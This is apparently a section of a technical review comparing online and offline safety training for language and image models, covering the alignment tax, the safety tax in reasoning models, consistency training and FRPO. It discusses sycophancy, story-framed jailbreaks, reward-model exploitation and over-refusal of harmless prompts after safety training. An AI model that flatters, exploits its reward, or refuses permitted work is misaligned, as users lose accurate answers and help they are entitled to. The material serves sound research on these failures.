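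Training on easier prompts can also improve results on harder ones. The base model never drew a dolphin riding a bike, and Black and colleagues say that training on that prompt alone would probably not have helped. The model got better at it because it learned from prompts with other animals and activities. A developer could similarly include prompts that sometimes produce a safe picture and hope that the improvement carries over to harder prompts.

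Offline data avoid the problem because they let the generator learn from safe pictures that it would almost never produce for the original prompt. AlignGuard generates these pictures from rewritten captions, and DUO makes them by editing unsafe pictures.

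## Safety training of language models

Several years before *SafeDiffusion-R1*, OpenAI used online reinforcement learning to change how a language model answers people. The result conflicts with the preprint's claim, because online training made the model lose some of its abilities, and adding fixed data from its original training restored most of them.

### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3, a model that continues whatever text it receives. Contractors wrote example answers for SFT. They also ranked sets of outputs, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their rankings. OpenAI then used PPO to train the model on its own new outputs, rewarding those the reward model scored highly and applying a KL penalty for moving away from the SFT model. During training,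 OpenAI prioritized helpfulness to the user over harmlessness, so this was only partly safety training.

The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few solved examples. The last column is for InstructGPT itself, which also trained on some of GPT-3's pre-training text.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pre-training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
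| DROP (calculations from a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (a series of questions about a text) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest ending) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an alignment tax. PPO trained on recent samples and had a KL penalty, yet it scored well below SFT on four of the five tests. However, PPO started from a different model than the one in the SFT column. The SFT model had trained for 16 epochs on the contractors' answers, while PPO's starting model had trained on them for two, with a tenth of its data coming from pre-training. The table therefore can't show exactly how much PPO lowered the scores.

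The remedy was to add a third term to PPO's objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pre}}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(x)\right].$$

The last term is ordinary supervised training on text from $D_{\text{pre}}$, GPT-3's pre-training data. Adding this offline data recovered about three quarters of the performance lost during online training on DROP and translation, and all of it on the other three tests. The contractors liked the model's answers about as much as before.

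A stronger KL penalty could not replace training on pre-training text. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty to 100 times its usual strength and measured it against GPT-3 itself, but the reading scores still did not recover and the reward fell considerably. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts, mostly requests from OpenAI's customers, while the pre-training text covers far more.

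Differences in the rewards and tests may explain why PPO did so much worse here than GRPO did in Chen and colleagues' experiments. GRPO's reward came from a program that checked answers, while InstructGPT's came from a model of human preferences, which PPO can exploit. The tests may also exaggerate the damage. SQuADv2 and DROP compare the model's output with a short reference answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences loses points even when it is right.

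The loss also occurs in models other than OpenAI's. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues later found that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced performance on translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Of the remedies they tried, merging models worked best.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

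Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and safety training can badly damage this skill. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "safety tax" for this loss, which is $\Delta_d$ with reasoning tests as the non-target tasks.

The researchers fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen 32B, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers that came from outside the model. In the DirectRefusal data set, every question has the same short piece of reasoning and a refusal. The SafeChain data set contains long reasoning written by a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the average score on three tests of mathematics and science and the share of harmful answers to 1,000 test questions.

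| Model | Reasoning (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal made the model almost completely safe on this test, but left it worse at reasoning than Qwen was before reasoning training. SafeChain reduced the model's reasoning ability less, but removed only about half of the harmful answers.

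When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on the SafeChain data, its score on GPQA, a set of 198 hard science questions, fell by only one point. The same training lowered the score of s1.1-32B by seven points and that of LIMO32B by eight. They suggest that the distilled model lost less because it had already been trained on similar text. But its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent, so it also learned less. A small safety gain does not guarantee a small loss, however, since LIMO32B lost eight points even though its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

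### Safe answers in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the idea about familiar text directly. They asked s1.1-7B, a smaller version of the same model, to rewrite the reasoning and answer from each training example in its own words. When a rewrite was too long or contained comments on the task, they kept the original text. They then ran SFT on the rewritten data with the same settings as on the original data. The model wrote its versions once, before training, so this is offline training on partly self-generated data.

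Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8 percent on four reasoning and knowledge tests and gave safe answers 38.3 percent of the time. The table shows both scores after training on three data sets.

| Training data | Reasoning, original text (%) | Reasoning, rewritten (%) | Safe answers, original text (%) | Safe answers, rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
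| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Both versions produced nearly the same safety, so this is close to a comparison at equal safety gain. With DirectRefusal and R1-ACT, rewriting prevented more than half of the loss. This is the best evidence so far that the source of the text matters in safety training too. The model still lost 9 to 16 points with the rewritten data, much as Self-SFT still caused forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

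The benefit of rewriting might also come from variety. DirectRefusal repeats one stock piece of reasoning 1,000 times, and R1-ACT follows a fixed three-step structure, so rephrasing them breaks up the repetition. STAR-1's reasoning is less uniform, and rewriting it helped by only 3.4 points. Having a different model rewrite the same data would separate the effect of variety from that of familiarity, but Xie and colleagues did not try this.

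They also found that the loss grew as they added more of the original DirectRefusal examples and shrank as they replaced more of them with rewritten ones. They measured how far the model had moved by comparing its answers to mathematics problems before and after training. Because mathematics is one of the abilities that training may reduce, a link between that distance and the loss is close to true by definition. The figures are also noisy, since two runs that both seem to use 600 original examples scored 16.4 and 29.0 percent.

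In one experiment, Xie and colleagues trained a small LoRA adapter on the rewritten DirectRefusal data at a lower learning rate. The model gave safe answers 98.7 percent of the time and averaged 59.2 percent on the reasoning tests, slightly higher than before training. The control adapter, trained on the original data, is unusable for comparison because it scored exactly the same as the untrained model on all three tests in the safety average, so it apparently learned nothing. The successful run still shows that offline training on synthetic data can make a reasoning model much safer without a measured loss of reasoning.

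### Harmless requests

A model can keep its reasoning ability and still become less useful if it refuses too much. XSTest measures this with harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Before safety training, s1.1-7B refused none of them. After training on the original STAR-1 or DirectRefusal data, it refused about half. After training on R1-ACT, which includes harmless requests and has the model assess each request before deciding whether to answer, it refused about a fifth.

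Teaching a model to refuse takes very little data. After training on ten examples from any of the three sets, the model gave safe answers 88 to 98 percent of the time. But the ten R1-ACT examples were all harmful requests, and after training on them the model refused 56 percent of harmless requests, compared with 19 percent after training on the full set. Xie and colleagues conclude that safety training mostly activates knowledge the model already has. If so, much of the training in these studies may increase the damage without making the model safer.

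In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained five models that DeepSeek had distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They collected 15,000 harmful prompts and instructed DeepSeek-R1 to look for risks and refuse clearly when answering them. They then fine-tuned the smaller models on its reasoning and refusals. The data were offline and came from another model, though the smaller models had already learned from that model during distillation.

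The next table gives each model's mean score on four tests of mathematics, science and programming, and the share of harmless XSTest prompts it refused completely. The mean excludes a fifth test, TruthfulQA, which measures truthfulness. Every model's score on that test improved, which raises the averages Zhang and colleagues report.

| Model size | Reasoning and programming (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
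|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 40.8 → 38.8 | 18.0 → 72.0 |
| 7B | 59.5 → 58.5 | 8.4 → 88.8 |
| 8B | 55.4 → 54.6 | 6.8 → 35.6 |
| 14B | 68.0 → 69.1 | 4.8 → 23.6 |
| 32B | 71.0 → 69.9 | 4.8 → 18.8 |

Four of the five models lost one or two points, and the fifth gained one. The programming score fell in all five, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. The safety gain was large. Every model's harmfulness score on plain harmful requests fell to zero, and the 32B model's score under one automated jailbreak fell from 0.73 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

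Zhang and colleagues attribute the fact that there was only a small loss in reasoning to the familiar style of the training text. Mild training could explain this equally well. They made one pass over the data at a learning rate of 0.000005, while Huang and colleagues made five passes over theirs at ten times that rate. Joshi and colleagues showed for other tasks that milder training settings alone can remove most of the forgetting.

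Training made the 7B model refuse far more harmless prompts, although Zhang and colleagues describe the increase in such refusals as slight. All 15,000 training prompts called for a refusal, so the data contained no examples of prompts the models should answer. Training an image generator on unsafe prompts alone has the same weakness. Mixing in harmless prompts should reduce it, whether the training is online or offline.

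### Safety rules in the reasoning

Zhang and colleagues took the idea for their data from deliberative alignment, a method Guan and colleagues proposed in 2024. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the model receives written safety policies for different kinds of request and decides in its reasoning whether to refuse. They tried this with DeepSeek-R1, but the model sometimes placed an unsafe request in a less restricted category during its reasoning and then gave a harmful answer. They therefore chose prompts that plainly called for refusal and replaced the policies with a simple instruction.

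Self-generated safety data can teach the wrong behaviour if the model misapplies the rules, however closely the text matches the model's usual output. The answers therefore need to be checked, as they are by the reward in online training. Zhang and colleagues did this by removing every response that did not contain an explicit refusal.

### Consistency training

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner et al., 2025) describes a way to get safe answers from a model by changing the prompt. A model may refuse a plain request for bomb-making instructions but comply when the request is part of a story. It may also answer a question correctly but switch to a wrong answer when the user suggests one, a fault called sycophancy. In both cases, the model already behaves well on the plain version of the prompt.

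Irpan and colleagues' main method, which Chua and colleagues developed earlier, has the model answer the plain prompts before training starts. One epoch of SFT then trains it to give the same answers to the altered prompts. Irpan and colleagues call these answers fresh because the model has just produced them. As in Self-SFT, the answers are on-policy only at the start of training and soon become off-policy as the model changes.

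In one experiment on sycophancy, researchers trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from Google, either on their own answers or on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. The models trained on their own answers resisted wrong suggestions better, except for one tie, and scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Training on their own answers did not lower MMLU accuracy, and it raised the accuracy of the two largest Gemma models by about two standard errors.

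This supports using self-generated data, but it does not isolate the effect of the answers' source, since GPT-3.5's answers both came from a different model and were of lower quality. MMLU is also an imperfect test of retention here, because the training data consisted largely of multiple-choice questions. Irpan and colleagues suggest that one of their methods may simply prepare the models for such questions.

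Another method, activation consistency training, uses no training answers. It trains the model to match its internal activations on the altered prompt to those on the plain one, over the words that both prompts end with. This reduced sycophancy about as well as training on answers did, but was less effective against jailbreaks.

Consistency training avoids the shortage of safe samples that can stall reinforcement learning. Suppose a model refuses a jailbroken request once in 1,000 attempts but refuses the plain request 99 times in 100. GRPO would need about 1,000 samples to find a refusal to the jailbroken version, while consistency training usually needs one sample from the plain version. However, the method can only extend good behaviour the model already shows, so it can't teach a model to refuse something it always helps with.

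### When preference training weakens refusals

Razin and colleagues use the term likelihood displacement for DPO's tendency to make the preferred answer less likely along with the rejected one. If the training is meant to teach refusals, the lost probability can go to harmful answers.

A small invented example shows how. Suppose that a model can begin its reply to a harmful request in three ways. It gives each opening $y$ a score $z_y = w_y \cdot h$, where $h$ is its internal state and $w_y$ a fixed vector, and exponentiates and normalizes the scores to get probabilities. A DPO step that changes only $h$ moves it along $w_c - w_r$, the difference between the vectors for the preferred and rejected openings. The scores therefore change by

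$$\Delta z_y = \eta\, w_y \cdot (w_c - w_r),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Let the training pair prefer a polite refusal to a blunt one, with $\eta = 0.5$:

| Opening | $w_y$ | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that" (preferred) | (2, 1) | −0.5 | 45% | 33% |
| "No" (rejected) | (3, 0) | −1.5 | 45% | 12% |
| "Sure" (not in the data) | (−2, 1) | +1.5 | 10% | 55% |

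The training step made the polite refusal, which had been as likely as the blunt one, 2.7 times as likely, which lowered the loss. But the two refusals have similar vectors, and the blunt one is further along the first coordinate, which separates refusing from complying. Moving the model away from the blunt refusal therefore also moved it towards "Sure". The model now complies more than half the time, although both training answers were refusals.

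Pairing each refusal with a harmful answer avoids this failure. If "Sure" were the rejected opening, $h$ would move along (4, 0), which would lower the score of "Sure" and raise the scores of both refusals. In online training, the model would produce "Sure" during training as it became more common, and a safety reward would then lower its probability, a correction that a fixed set of pairs doesn't provide.

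Displacement reduces the intended safety gain $\Delta_g$, so it is a reason to prefer online training even if effects on other abilities are ignored. Displacement may not be common in practice. Irpan and colleagues used DPO as a baseline, treating the model's answer to the plain prompt as preferred and its answer to the altered prompt as rejected. DPO was extremely effective against sycophancy in their smallest model but worked worse than the other methods on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They do not say whether displacement was the reason.

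### Online training for safety in reasoning models

None of these studies trains one reasoning model on the same safety prompts with both SFT and on-policy reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues tested rewritten data only with SFT, and they list the lack of reinforcement learning experiments as a limitation. It is therefore unclear how much of the remaining safety tax training on fresh samples would remove.

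Researchers have begun to use GRPO for safety training, usually with changes. Xie and colleagues describe RECAP, in which the model's reasoning starts with a few unsafe sentences it did not write, and GRPO rewards the model for recovering from them. Models trained this way refused harmful questions more reliably and harmless ones less often. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* describes another GRPO-based method that emphasizes hard examples, but reports that a slight loss of general ability remained.

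Some developers combine the two approaches. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) starts with SFT on examples of safety-aware reasoning. It then selects prompts of moderate difficulty and trains on them by reinforcement learning with several rewards that a program can check. The SFT and the prompt selection each make it more likely that a group of samples contains both good and bad answers, which GRPO needs. But if SFT has damaged the model's reasoning, sampling from that model during reinforcement learning will not by itself repair the damage.

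DeepSeek took a similar approach with R1. Its report, as quoted by Huang and colleagues, describes a second stage of reinforcement learning meant to make the model more helpful and harmless while refining its reasoning. Because this stage combines these goals, the reward can directly discourage any loss of reasoning ability, whereas Huang and colleagues trained on safety data alone. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek rates the model's inherent safety as moderate, comparable to that of GPT-4o.

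### When later training erodes safety

Models can also forget how to answer safely. Huang and colleagues report in their first table that learning to reason raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7 percent in Qwen 32B to 60.4 percent in s1.1-32B. The other two reasoning models built on Qwen 32B reached 50.7 and 29.5 percent. All three learned by SFT on reasoning written by other models or people, so these results fit the view that external data cause forgetting.

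Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a model will keep refusing harmful requests either. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found some evidence that DeepSeek-R1 is substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built it from. R1's training had several stages, so the comparison doesn't show which one made it less safe. In Chen and colleagues' more controlled runs, training with GRPO on arithmetic or general knowledge caused almost no average loss across a set of tests, two of which measured safety.

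*GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) reduces the damage from later SFT by mixing in safety examples that the model helps to produce. The model writes prompts about safety topics and then answers them. Filters remove duplicate, off-topic or strangely worded prompts. A separate guard model flags unsafe answers, and a revision step turns these into refusals. The resulting examples make up a tenth of the training data, and the new task supplies the rest.

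Fang and colleagues trained four chat models on five tasks, such as school mathematics and medical questions. The table gives the average share of harmful answers afterwards, in percent, for each source of safety data:

| Model | No safety data | Aegis (public) | BeaverTails (public) | GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.95 | 2.53 | 14.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 | 6.28 | 3.62 | 31.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 16.41 | 11.78 | 42.21 | 10.70 |
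| Mistral | 45.54 | 12.81 | 43.42 | 13.68 |

Although BeaverTails is a safety data set, adding it made three of the four models far less safe than adding nothing. Fang and colleagues attribute this to unverified, low-quality answers. GR-SAP improved safety in all four models, usually lowering performance on the new task by less than one point. But Mistral's accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of pronouns, was nine points lower than without the safety data.

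The theory behind the method is that a model's own answers can stand in for the secret data that its developer used for safety training. If $C_s$ is the distribution of that data, with prompts from $D_s$ and answers from $\mu_s$, and $\hat C$ is the synthetic version, with prompts from $\hat D$ and answers from the model $\pi_0$, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(C_s \,\|\, \hat C) = D_{\text{KL}}(D_s \,\|\, \hat D) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_s}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mu_s(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right].$$

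The first term measures how well the synthetic prompts match the originals. The second measures how well the model learned its original training data, which Fang and colleagues assume it did almost perfectly. The assumption holds up for OLMo 2, whose developers published their training data, since the model's raw answers protected it against forgetting about as well as the original data did.

Mixing in Llama 3's own raw answers barely reduced harmful answers, from 6.28 percent with no safety data to 5.91 percent, because the raw answers reproduced the model's existing mistakes. Removing the unsafe answers lowered the rate to 4.99 percent, and replacing them with refusals lowered it to 0.58 percent. Most of the protection therefore came from correcting the model on requests it used to get wrong.

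More safety data did not always help. When Fang and colleagues trained Llama 3 on school mathematics and raised the share of safety data in the training mix from 10 to 30 percent, harmful answers on one jailbreak test rose from 0.86 to 8.07 percent. They measured only harmful answers and accuracy on the new task, so a model that had started refusing harmless requests would still have looked successful.

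### Making safety last

GR-SAP protects a model only if whoever fine-tunes it uses the method. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* instead changes the original safety training so that the result survives ordinary fine-tuning later. Its method, FRPO, maximizes the reward of the worst model that later training might produce:

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\left[r(x,y)\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le \rho.$$

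$Q$ stands for the fine-tuned model and $\rho$ for how far fine-tuning may move it, on average over the prompts. (The full objective also has the usual KL penalty.) The worst $Q$ turns out to be the current model with its outputs reweighted towards low rewards, $Q \propto \pi_\theta\, e^{-r/\lambda}$. It is the mirror image of the ideal policy $\pi^*$, which reweights outputs towards high rewards. With $\lambda$ as a setting that the developer chooses, the problem becomes one of maximizing

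$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\right].$$

When $\lambda$ is very large, FRPO's objective is the average reward that GRPO maximizes. When $\lambda$ is small, the worst outputs largely determine its value. A model that always gets a reward of 0.8 has the same average reward as one that gets 1 in 80 percent of cases and 0 in the rest, but with $\lambda = 0.2$ the first scores 0.80 and the second only 0.32. FRPO therefore favours models that are consistently fairly safe over models that are usually very safe but occasionally harmful.

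The experiments trained Mistral and Qwen 2.5 7B for safety with either GRPO or FRPO, using 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. Both methods produced equally safe models at first. Subsequent SFT on general instructions or school mathematics reduced the safety of the GRPO models more than that of the FRPO models, especially for Mistral. Mistral learned the mathematics about as well after FRPO (56.2 percent) as after GRPO (55.5 percent), so learning less does not explain why the FRPO version stayed safer.

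GRPO trained these models for safety using samples from the model being trained, but ordinary SFT afterwards still weakened their safety behaviour. On-policy training may protect what a model already knows, but it did not make the new behaviour last.

In a similar experiment, models trained by GRPO and by FRPO both solved 73.0 percent of a set of mathematics problems. After SFT on programming, the GRPO model solved 42.3 percent and the best FRPO model solved 64.5 percent. The two were equally good at programming.

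In a third test, the researchers used GRPO, an online method, for the later training. This was meant to make the safety-trained models more helpful, but it also eroded their safety, more so in the models whose original training was closest to plain GRPO. A reward for helpfulness can favour answering requests that the model used to refuse. Sampling from the current model does not prevent the loss of refusals in that case, because the reward encourages it. A developer who wants to preserve refusals during reinforcement learning on another goal has to include harmful prompts and a safety reward in that training, or test for the loss afterwards.
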